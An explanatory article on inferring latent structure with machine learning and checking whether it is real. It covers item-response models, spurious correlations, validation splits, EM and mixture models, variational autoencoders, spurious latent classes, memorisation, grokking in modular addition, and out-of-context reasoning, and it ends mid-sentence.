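# Finding hidden structure in data with machine learning, and checking whether it is real

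## What hidden structure is, and what can be claimed about it

A latent variable is an unrecorded quantity that a method infers from the quantities recorded in a dataset, which are called observed variables. The hidden structure of a dataset consists of its latent variables and the way they produce the observed ones. Machine-learning methods search for such structure in many fields, for example to sort patients into subtypes of a disease, estimate the causes behind a set of symptoms, or recover an equation of motion from recorded paths. All of these methods can mislead, so much of the work is checking their results. An algorithm set to find four groups of patients returns four groups whether or not the patients fall into groups, and the groups may match the four hospitals that supplied the records.

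An exam is the everyday case. The marked answers are the observed variables, and each candidate's ability is latent. Ability leaves its traces in the answers and nowhere else, so examiners have to infer it from responses to single questions, or items, as *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) explains for traits of this kind. The simplest formula for doing so is the Rasch model:

P(correct answer) = σ(θ − β)

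Here θ is the candidate's ability, β is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. Models of this family help score the SAT, the American college admissions test. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies the same formula to AI coding agents, with programming tasks as the questions.

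The inferred ability depends on the formula as well as on the answers. A common extension multiplies θ − β by a second number for each question, its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If the discrimination is zero, strong and weak candidates do equally well, so the question gives no information about their ability. Under the Rasch model, two candidates with the same number of right answers on the same paper get the same ability. Under the extended model, their abilities may differ, because a right answer on a highly discriminating question counts for more. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, warns that this leads to misreadings when evaluators don't state which model they chose. Other differences are harmless. For example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Identifiability is the question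 of whether the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer, apart from harmless changes like this.

### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, such as the label "cow" for a photograph of a cow. Unsupervised learning uses no labels and finds groups or other regularities in the data. Self-supervised learning takes the answers from the data by hiding part of each example, often the next word of a text, and training a model to predict it from the rest.

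A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the right answer. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss on the training data. Developers keep other examples aside as test data because the training loss is a biased guide to performance on new data. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains that this bias arises because the model depends on the same examples used to score it. A model overfits when it fits accidental features of its training examples, so that its loss is low on those examples and high on the test data.

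Even a model that does not overfit is only one of many possible models. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them training finds. A method's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some kinds of solution over others when the data allow several.

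### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment that has become the standard illustration of what can go wrong. Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" then gives a low training loss, although it does not depend on the animal at all. If nine in ten animals of each kind stand on their usual ground, the rule is right 90% of the time, but it misclassifies every cow on a beach.

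The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which in machine learning most often means an association that holds in the available data but fails when the conditions that produced it change. A model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. Statisticians instead call any correlation spurious if it is not causal, whether it comes from coincidence or a third variable. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that 44% described the problem as a failure to generalise, while 4% used a causal definition.

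Climate is one reason for the correlation. A dry climate makes the ground sandy and also leads people to keep camels. A third factor that influences both the input (the picture) and the outcome (the species), and so makes them correlate, is called a confounder. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a similar case in photographs of birds, where the bird's characteristics determine both its surroundings and its label.

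The famous evidence about cows is only three photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), shown with the labels that a commercial image tagger gave them. The tagger labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water and seashore but no animal, and its closest label for another seaside picture was "mammal". *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) wrongly credits Beery and colleagues with training a network on cows and camels. The three pictures illustrate a failure, but they are too few to show how common it is. Beery and colleagues' experiment with wildlife cameras, described below, is much better evidence of that.

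### Three claims about one pattern

Someone who reports that cows tend to appear on green ground may mean that the pattern exceeds chance in this sample, that it holds in new data, or that it reflects the process that produced the data. These claims are easy to confuse. Shmueli (2011) complained in *To Explain or to Predict?* that researchers in many disciplines assume that a model that explains well will also predict well.

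The claim about the sample needs a comparison with data in which the pattern is absent. Suppose we have ten photographs of cows, all on green, and ten of camels, all on sand, and we shuffle the species labels. Only one of the 184,756 ways to assign ten "cow" labels to the twenty pictures puts them all on green pictures. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the pattern, provided that ground colour was the only feature anyone tried. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another until some colour correlates with acne. If twenty independent, irrelevant features are each tested at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A fair comparison has to repeat the whole search on the shuffled data.

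A pattern can pass that test and still not appear in the next batch of photographs. Suppose one photographer took all twenty pictures on a single day, always facing north, with the cows at a farm in the morning and the camels at a market in the afternoon. Shadows fall to the left in every cow picture and to the right in every camel picture. This match is as perfect as the one with the grass, and it isn't a coincidence, because the photographer's schedule caused it. But it wouldn't hold in other photographers' pictures. *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience* makes the same point about brain recordings, where a statistically significant effect does not always carry over to future recordings.

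The same paper suggests that a social divide adds to the confusion, because hypothesis tests dominate in university departments while predictive methods are perhaps more common in industry.

Showing that a pattern holds in new data requires testing its predictions on examples that were not used to find it. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* advises researchers to use the word "prediction" only when they have done such a check, and to say which kind. Internal validation uses a held-out part of the same dataset, external validation uses an independent dataset, and prospective validation uses data collected after the model was built. The shadow rule would pass internal validation on the photographer's own album but fail external validation, so a claim that a pattern holds in new data is incomplete unless it specifies which new data.

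Accurate predictions on new data, even for years, do not establish what process produced the data. A rule that identifies cows by the grass around them will keep working as long as people photograph cows in pastures, but it will mistake a camel on a lawn for a cow. In Bell and Wang's example, the tidal range very reliably predicts how bright the night will be because the phase of the moon drives both. Altering the tide would not change the light. Although Polson, Sokolov and Soyer (2026) argue in *Everything Is Prediction* that modern machine learning is entirely prediction, they also state the general rule that no amount of held-out accuracy turns the probability of an outcome given that one observes some input into its probability given that one sets that input.

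The wrong causal account can even predict more accurately than the right one. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise with a variance of 10, and X₂ equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1. The best prediction of Y from both variables weights X₁ by 1/11 and X₂ by 10/11. Its mean squared error on fresh data from the same source is 0.91, while the prediction Y = X₁, which uses only the cause, has an error of 10. But if someone resets X₂ by hand, the formula that uses both variables can be wrong by any amount, while Y = X₁ is still right on average.

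Evidence about the process behind a pattern comes from changing something. A researcher can paste the same cow onto sand and see whether the model's answer changes, or collect photographs where the suspected confounder differs, such as camels in a green European zoo. The evidence also has to rule out rival explanations. Even when an explanation is true, a small sample can provide only weak statistical support for it. Humps separate two camels from two cows perfectly, for good biological reasons, but randomly shuffled labels reproduce that result one time in six.

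### What a random test split supports

Machine learning researchers usually check a model with a random split. They shuffle the data, train the model on most of it and test on the rest. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare the resulting score to a mark in a psychological test. The observed score stands for a latent quantity, the average error the model would make on an endless supply of examples from the same source. This inference is sound if the test examples are independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that the guaranteed bound on the gap between the test error and this average error shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so four times as many examples halve the bound. Developers who revise the model after looking at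 the test results lose this guarantee, because the revised model is no longer independent of the test data.

All of these conditions can hold even if the model relies only on the grass. Shuffling gives the training and test photographs nearly the same share of cows on pasture, so a rule that is right 90% of the time in one set is right about 90% of the time in the other. A larger test set only makes that estimate more precise. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that shuffling also destroys useful information. If 80% of the cows from one country stand on grass and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that the association depends on where the data come from. Pooling and shuffling the photographs from the two countries removes this evidence.

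In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in a collection of children's chest X-rays from file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. They first tested it by cross-validation inside the training pool, splitting the pool into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sick and on healthy children, was 0.992. On the official test set, which the dataset's creators supply separately, it was 0.496, no better than chance. Pretrained image classifiers in the same study reached 0.77 to 0.83 on the official test set, so the X-rays do contain a signal that carries over. But researchers who pool the two sets and split them afresh, as some have done, risk getting a high score that comes from file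 properties rather than from the children's lungs.

Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on wildlife camera images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of images taken on other days at the same locations, and 41% of images from new locations in the same region with the same species. When they cropped the images to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, so differences in background can't fully explain the gap.

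A random split can also mislead about which model is best. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), the median precision across many model configurations was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on new devices and 0.532 on new people. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, those with higher random-split scores tended to do worse on new devices and new people, with rank correlations of −0.56 and −0.65. The study therefore reports the random-split result only as an upper bound.

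Random splits are still right for some tasks. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of models for tabular data, describes two people with the same card payment records. Alice wants to find past frauds among transactions nobody has investigated. Her unlabelled cases come from the same historical pool as her labelled ones, so a random split is right, and a stricter test would understate how well her model works. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. He needs a temporal split, with every test transaction later than the training data, because a random split would overstate how well his model works. Someone who has to predict for unseen customers or hospitals needs a grouped split, which keeps all records of one customer or hospital on the same side. Each of these tests covers only the change it imitates. Testing on photographs from a new country may reveal the grass rule, but it won't show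 how well the model works with next year's cameras.

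## Fitting a model with hidden variables

In the exam example, examiners decide in advance that ability is a single number and that it affects the answers through a particular formula. In other explicit methods, the analyst also first chooses what kind of thing the latent variable is, and an algorithm then finds the values that best fit the data. If the latent variable is a category, such as a subtype of a disease, analysts usually use mixture models or k-means. If it varies by degree, they use principal component analysis or factor analysis, which fit straight lines and flat planes, or autoencoders, which can fit curves.

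### Groups

A mixture model describes the data as a blend of K groups, called components, each with its own distribution. Most often that distribution is normal, with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², and component k supplies a share πₖ of the data. The latent variable is the label of the component that each data point came from. Because nobody recorded the labels, the density of a value x has to add up all the possibilities:

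p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, σ_K²)

The log-likelihood of a dataset is the sum of log p(x) over its points. To fit the model, we find the shares, means and variances that maximize this sum.

We could average each group to get its mean if we knew the labels, or work out the probable labels from the means, but both are unknown. The expectation-maximization algorithm (EM), which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named in 1977, starts from a guess at the means and alternates between estimating the labels and updating the means. The E-step computes the probability that each component produced each point, called the component's responsibility for that point. The M-step then moves each component's mean to the average of all the points, weighted by its responsibilities. In the full version, the M-step also updates the shares and variances.

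One round is short enough to do by hand. Take the data 1, 2, 6 and 7, and two components with equal shares, a variance of 1 and starting means of 3 and 5. The first component's responsibility for a point x works out as

1 / (1 + exp(2x − 8))

which gives 0.998 for the point 1, 0.982 for 2, 0.018 for 6 and 0.002 for 7. These add up to 2, so the first component's new mean is (0.998 × 1 + 0.982 × 2 + 0.018 × 6 + 0.002 × 7) / 2, or about 1.54. By symmetry the other mean moves to about 6.46. A second round takes them to 1.5001 and 6.4999, and after that almost nothing changes.

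K-means does the same thing without the probabilities. It assigns each point entirely to the nearest mean, moves each mean to the average of its points, and repeats. Here the means reach 1.5 and 6.5 in one round. K-means is fast and often good enough, but it doesn't show which assignments are doubtful. It would put a new point at 4.01 in the upper group, while the mixture model would give that point a 51% chance of belonging there. K-means also relies on distance alone, so it tends to cut long or spread-out groups in two. A mixture model can give each component its own width and direction.

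That flexibility comes with more assumptions, which affect the answer. *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) points out that even a slightly wrong variance can change the group means that the method estimates. The same four data points show an extreme case. If the analyst assumes a variance of 9 instead of 1, EM starts from the same means of 3 and 5 but moves both towards 4, so the two groups disappear.

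### Why EM climbs, and where it gets stuck

EM never lowers the likelihood, and the reason also explains how variational autoencoders work. Let q be any set of probabilities for the label of a point x. Then

log p(x) = bound(q) + KL(q ‖ true label probabilities)

where the true label probabilities are those that follow from the model's current means. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, it is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. The bound therefore never exceeds the log-likelihood. The E-step sets q to the true label probabilities, so that the bound equals the log-likelihood. The M-step then chooses the means that make the bound as high as possible, and the log-likelihood has to end up at least as high as the bound. In the example, the log-likelihood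 starts at −11.41. The M-step raises the bound to −7.16, and the log-likelihood at the new means is −6.95.

EM never lowers the likelihood, so it can stop at a solution that is not the best one. If both means start at 3, every responsibility is one half, and both means move to 4 and stay there, with a log-likelihood of −16.68. Any difference between the two starting means would prevent this, but some failures persist when the starting values change slightly. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes one with three groups, two close together and one far away. Suppose one mean starts between the two neighbouring groups and the other two start in the distant group. To reach the correct solution, one of those two would have to cross the empty space, but the first small steps in that direction lower the likelihood. EM therefore leaves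 one mean covering the two neighbouring groups and two means sharing the distant group.

The usual remedy, recommended in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), is to run EM from several starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. This works well when there are few groups. But with ten equally large groups, the chance that ten randomly chosen data points all come from different groups is only 0.04%. EM can recover from some uneven starts, but Jin and colleagues prove that for some mixtures, even well-separated ones, the number of random restarts needed grows exponentially with the number of groups. Choosing starting centers that are far apart works better. The highest likelihood can also mislead if the variances are free to change, because a component can shrink onto a single data point and drive the likelihood to infinity.

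### Dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Suppose candidates sit two exams, and the two sets of marks each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The first component is proportional to the sum of the two marks and accounts for 90% of the total variance, so one number per candidate can replace two with little loss. But variance depends on units, so multiplying one exam's marks by ten makes the first component almost identical to that exam's mark.

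Factor analysis is a model of how the data arose, in which each observed variable is a weighted sum of a few shared factors plus its own noise. The factors have to explain the correlations between variables, and any variation specific to one variable counts as noise. Suppose an examiner marks one essay at random. If those marks vary widely enough, they can dominate a PCA, but factor analysis gives the essay a weight near zero because its marks don't correlate with anything else. PCA is therefore the natural choice for compressing data, and factor analysis for estimating a common cause.

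It can be hard to tell dimensions from groups. Suppose there are two kinds of patient, and one kind scores higher on every symptom. Even if the symptoms are unrelated within each kind, they correlate in the whole sample, and a single factor called "severity" reproduces all the correlations. Muthén notes in *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling* that a model with k − 1 factors can perfectly fit the variances and correlations that k classes produce, and that a class model can likewise fit those that factors produce. He regards the two as complementary views of one reality. That is reasonable for a description, but a doctor may need to know whether there are two diseases or one disease with varying severity. The whole distribution of scores can help, because two well-separated classes leave few patients in the middle, where a normally distributed factor puts most of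 them.

### Curved structure

Imagine points spread evenly along a semicircle. One number, the angle, fixes the position of each point exactly. PCA can only offer a straight line, and the best one accounts for 84% of the variance. An autoencoder can do better. It consists of two neural networks that train together: an encoder, which turns each input into a short code, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from the code. If both networks are linear, the best they can do is match PCA. With nonlinear networks the code can follow a curve. (Sparse autoencoders, a variant that researchers use to inspect language models, have long codes that are mostly zeros.)

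A plain autoencoder has no model of where codes should lie, so a code halfway between two familiar ones may decode to nonsense. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, turned the autoencoder into a latent-variable model. In their variational autoencoder, nature first draws a latent z from a standard normal distribution, called the prior, and then draws the data point x from a distribution that the decoder computes from z. EM won't work here, because nobody can compute the exact probabilities of z given x when the decoder is a neural network. The encoder approximates them instead. For each x it outputs a normal distribution q(z|x), with a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable. Training maximises the same kind of lower bound as in EM:

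bound(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is the average of log p(x|z) over codes z drawn from q(z|x). It is high when the decoder can rebuild x from those codes. Maximizing this term pushes the distributions q(z|x) for different inputs apart and makes each one narrow, because where they overlap, the same code could have come from more than one input, and the decoder can't rebuild them all from it.

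The KL term counters this by drawing every code towards the prior. For a latent variable with mean m and standard deviation s, it equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²). This is zero if m = 0 and s = 1, and 6.3 if m = 3 and s = 0.1, so the second code improves the objective only if it raises the reconstruction term by more than 6.3. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that without the KL term, the model could give each input its own remote, narrow code, which leaves a "fractured" latent space. The KL term makes codes overlap, and nearby codes then tend to decode to similar outputs.

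If a latent variable does not improve reconstruction enough to offset its KL penalty, training sets it to m = 0 and s = 1 for every input, and it carries no information. The number of latent variables that stay in use therefore depends partly on how noisy the analyst assumes the data to be. Assuming more noise gives reconstruction accuracy less weight, so fewer variables stay in use, much as the two groups disappeared when the assumed variance was 9.

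To train both networks by gradient descent, Kingma and Welling write each random code as z = m + s·ε, where ε is standard normal noise. All the randomness then comes from ε, and the result changes smoothly with m and s. The bound is still below the log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact one. EM closes this gap in every round, but a variational autoencoder can only narrow it, since the exact distribution is rarely a simple normal one.

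### How many components?

The likelihood on the training data is no guide to the number of components, because extra components let the model overfit. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each free parameter:

BIC = (number of parameters) × log(number of data points) − 2 × log-likelihood

The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. For the data 1, 2, 6 and 7, a single component with unit variance has a mean of 4 and a BIC of 34.7. Two components with equal shares have a BIC of 16.7, so the improvement in fit far outweighs the penalty for a second mean. BIC is an approximation for large samples, so this four-point example only shows the arithmetic. The older Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a fixed penalty of 2 per parameter. This is smaller than BIC's penalty in any sample of eight or more, so AIC tends to select more components.

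Held-out likelihood needs no penalty. The analyst fits models with one, two, three or more components to part of the data, computes the log-likelihood of the rest under each model, and picks the model with the highest value.

Both criteria favor models that describe the distribution of the data well. They reveal the number of real groups only if each group has the shape that the model assumes for its components. If the assumed shape is wrong, extra components improve predictions by compensating for the misfit, and the criteria favor adding them more strongly as the sample grows. Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, trace this problem to the difference between prediction and explanation that Shmueli described.

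### Classes that come from a wrong assumption

In 2003 the psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed that growth mixture models, which sort people into classes by how they change over time, can easily find several classes in a single population. They simulated one population with skewed scores and fitted mixtures of normal components. The usual criteria favored more than one class. A single normal curve can't fit both the bulk and the long tail of a skewed distribution, so a model with a component for each fits better.

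In *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020) repeated the design with 500 simulated samples per condition. Every sample came from one population measured on five occasions. The table gives the share of samples in which BIC was lower for two normal classes than for one.

| People per sample | Normal data | Mildly skewed data | More skewed data |
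|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| 800 | 3% | 15% | 41% |
| 3,200 | 0% | 86% | 100% |

A larger sample removes the error when the data are normal, but makes it nearly certain when they are skewed, even at these levels of skew, which the authors regard as common in social science. AIC did worse, favouring two classes in over 70% of samples even when the data were normal.

When Guerra-Peña and colleagues used skew-t components, which can be skewed and heavy-tailed, BIC never favoured a second class. But they simulated only one-class populations, so their results don't show how often such flexible components would merge two real groups into one class. BIC also doesn't reliably select the right family of components. In both skewed conditions with 3,200 people, a two-class model with symmetric, heavy-tailed components had the lowest average BIC of all the models, although it converged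 in fewer than half of the samples. On the reading scores of 3,856 real children, BIC selected four, five or six classes depending on the assumed shape of the components.

*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves how general the problem is for Bayesian mixture models, which assign a probability to each possible number of components. If the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions the probability of any particular number, including the true one, shrinks to zero as the data grow, and the estimate keeps rising. In the paper's simulations, this happened even when only 1% of the data came from a distribution of a different shape. With gene-expression data from mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the accepted number of cell types in a sample of 100 cells, then kept rising as the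 sample grew to 3,008 cells. Setting an upper limit on the number of components doesn't help much, because the estimate usually rises to the limit.

One response is to state how much misfit is acceptable. Li and colleagues compare the data assigned to each component with the component's assumed shape, ignore any mismatch below a chosen tolerance, and select the smallest number of components that minimises the remaining mismatch. They set the tolerance using similar datasets with known groups, or look for a number of components that stays best over a wide range of tolerances. On 80 sets of mouse cells with known types, the typical estimate was two too high with one measure of mismatch and one too low with another. These results are respectable, but the analyst still has to justify the tolerance. On a simpler set of blood-cell measurements, the method did worse than the older "elbow" rule,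 which stops adding clusters once they no longer reduce the spread within clusters by much.

Muthén, replying to Bauer and Curran, agrees that BIC cannot separate real classes from skewness but argues that analysts can check a fitted mixture of normal components by comparing the skewness it implies with the skewness in the data. In simulations with strongly non-normal data from one population, this check rejected the false two-class model in practically every sample of 600 people and in 67% to 77% of samples of 200. With mild skewness, it lacked power even in samples of 600. The check is also limited because enough normal components can reproduce any amount of skewness.

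Researchers often defend their classes by showing that the classes differ in some later outcome. Muthén concedes that this may prove little, because a continuous trait can produce the same difference. If someone divides adults into two classes at a height of 180 cm, people in the taller class will hit their heads on door frames more often, but they aren't a separate kind of person. Classes like these can still be useful, for example to decide which pupils should get extra help, as long as everyone treats the boundaries between them as cut-off points on a scale.

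## How neural networks pick up hidden structure from prediction alone

With the methods described so far, the analyst decides what kind of latent variable to look for. No one specifies a latent variable for a network trained only to predict, such as a language model that predicts the next word. The network may still learn to compute one, because that can lower its loss.

Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it many times, and records the flips but not which coin it was. A model has to predict each flip from the earlier ones. If it ignores the earlier flips, it is right half the time. Repeating the last flip makes it right 82% of the time, and predicting the majority result of the last three makes it right 88% of the time. With a long record it approaches 90%, the best possible accuracy. By then its running count of heads amounts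 to an estimate of which coin is in use, although no training example was labeled with the coin.

Training encourages a network to find hidden structure only as far as doing so improves its predictions. If two coins landed heads 51% and 49% of the time, identifying which one was being flipped would raise accuracy by one percentage point, and the network could easily fail to learn to do so. A network can also lower its training loss by memorising the examples, without finding any structure.

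### Memorising random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how well a neural network can memorise its training data. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. This is null data for a classifier, since the pictures no longer contain any information about the labels. A network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set but scored 85.75% on the test set.

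Training accuracy therefore can't show whether a network has found any real structure. Training time doesn't help much either, because the networks took only slightly longer to fit random labels than true ones. They also fitted images made of noise. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task.

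Networks trained on true labels do more than memorise, since memorising alone could not produce a score of 85.75% on new pictures. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted all of them, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. The networks were evidently learning what signal remained and memorising the rest. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that even when every label was random, networks also trained on altered copies of the images learned useful features in their earlier layers and fitted the labels only in the last ones.

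Training a network more than once can help expose memorisation. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have memorised the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on new ones. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of real structure than disagreement is of memorisation, because two networks may have learned the same shortcut.

### How a network learned to add

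The clearest case of a network moving from memorising examples to learning a general rule is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. Researchers train a network on part of the addition table and test it on the rest. They represent each number as an unrelated symbol, so the input doesn't show that 8 comes after 7.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tables like this. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of a table for division on a "clock" with 97 numbers. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half hardly moved until step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking". If they had stopped the run at step 10,000,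 the network would have seemed able only to memorise.

For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised the examples they saw but did not generalise, even when trained on 95% of the table. Those runs lasted only 100,000 steps, so the networks might have generalised with longer training.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table for 113 numbers. It had learned to place each number at an angle on a circle and to add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

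cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 for the cosine of the sum, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the sine. These are the cosine and sine of 90°, the angle of 3.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87 and 9 scores −1. With 113 numbers on one circle, the numbers just above and below the right answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer itself. The network separates these scores more widely by using five circles. Adding 1 moves a number 14/113 of a turn around the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn around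 the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the numbers just above and below it score about −2.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. The cosine formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything from the outputs except the waves at the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the key sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

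The same interventions show that the algorithm formed gradually, before the jump in accuracy. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised examples, and its training loss fell even with the key waves deleted. From then until pass 9,400, neither training nor test loss changed much, but deleting the waves harmed performance more and more. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, as the memorised solution disappeared.

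Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every weight towards zero. The trigonometric solution fits the data with smaller weights than the memorised one does, so weight decay favours it.

This way of tracking progress works only in hindsight, because it requires the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, notes that such measures typically have the same limitation.

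### What later work changed

Later studies have confirmed the trigonometry but revised the account of how and when it develops.

Whether all networks learn the same algorithm depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Earlier researchers had found "clock" networks, which add the two angles, and "pizza" networks, which average the two positions on the circle. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that although the two kinds do different arithmetic, both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a regularly spaced set of possible answers, and the overlap between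 the sets gives the right one. They predict that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and the trained networks fit that prediction well.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the neurons' outputs combine. Each neuron learns one frequency and gives a noisy answer, but with many neurons most of the noise cancels, much as in a vote. The random starting weights largely determine which frequency each neuron learns, so two networks can use different frequencies to compute the same sums.

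*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains why waves appear by deriving them from the data. For any fixed first number, the addition table shifts the second number round the clock. A shifted wave keeps the same frequency, so early in training each frequency grows almost independently of the others.

Their experiments also show how much the outcome depends on one setting. They trained a two-layer network on 80% of an addition table, with random labels on a tenth of the training examples.

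| Weight decay | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| 0 | All the training labels, including the random ones, but nothing that worked on the test set |
| 0.0001 | Nearly all the training labels, including the random ones, and the general rule |
| 0.0005 | The general rule, without the random labels |
| 0.001 | Training failed to converge |

The data and the network were the same in every row, so the difference comes from the inductive bias that weight decay adds.

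Weight decay isn't always necessary. Power and colleagues' million-step run used none, although Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise without it or some other form of regularisation. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes some such failures to rounding errors in the step that turns outputs into probabilities. Without weight decay, these errors can reduce the training signal from many examples to zero, so learning stops before the network generalises.

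The long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on test data isn't inevitable. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) concludes that the algorithm appears earlier than previously thought, and that grokking sharpens it. He examined small networks that had memorised 99% of their training data but got almost nothing right on the test set. He read off each neuron's main frequency and the positions of its waves, then replaced the actual weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and position, and the networks scored 85%. He did the same with networks that never generalised because 30% of their training labels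 were wrong, which raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 95.8%.

This conclusion is plausible but a little strong. The same procedure gives only chance accuracy on random weights, so the memorising networks do contain the frequencies and positions. But Swaroop supplied the shape of the waves, which he could do because he knew what the solution looked like. When he applied the procedure to networks with a different activation function, tanh, it scored about 1%, although those networks had learned to add almost perfectly. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that a network lacks an algorithm.

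Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something similar in three mid-sized language models that nobody trained specifically to add. They found that these models represent numbers along a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral. They propose that the models add by a version of the clock method, and checked this by altering the representations inside the models.

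### Facts scattered across the training data

A language model can also learn a specific fact that isn't stated in any training example. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed this by finetuning models, which means training existing models further on a smaller dataset. In one task, the examples gave distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 km away from it, so no single example was enough to identify the place, but together the distances were consistent only with Paris.

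The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers tested ten versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, each finetuned on about 25,000 examples covering five cities. On average, these versions named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use the fact to answer a question about which food people eat there, giving the right food an average probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

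There were five tasks in all, with these results for GPT-3.5:

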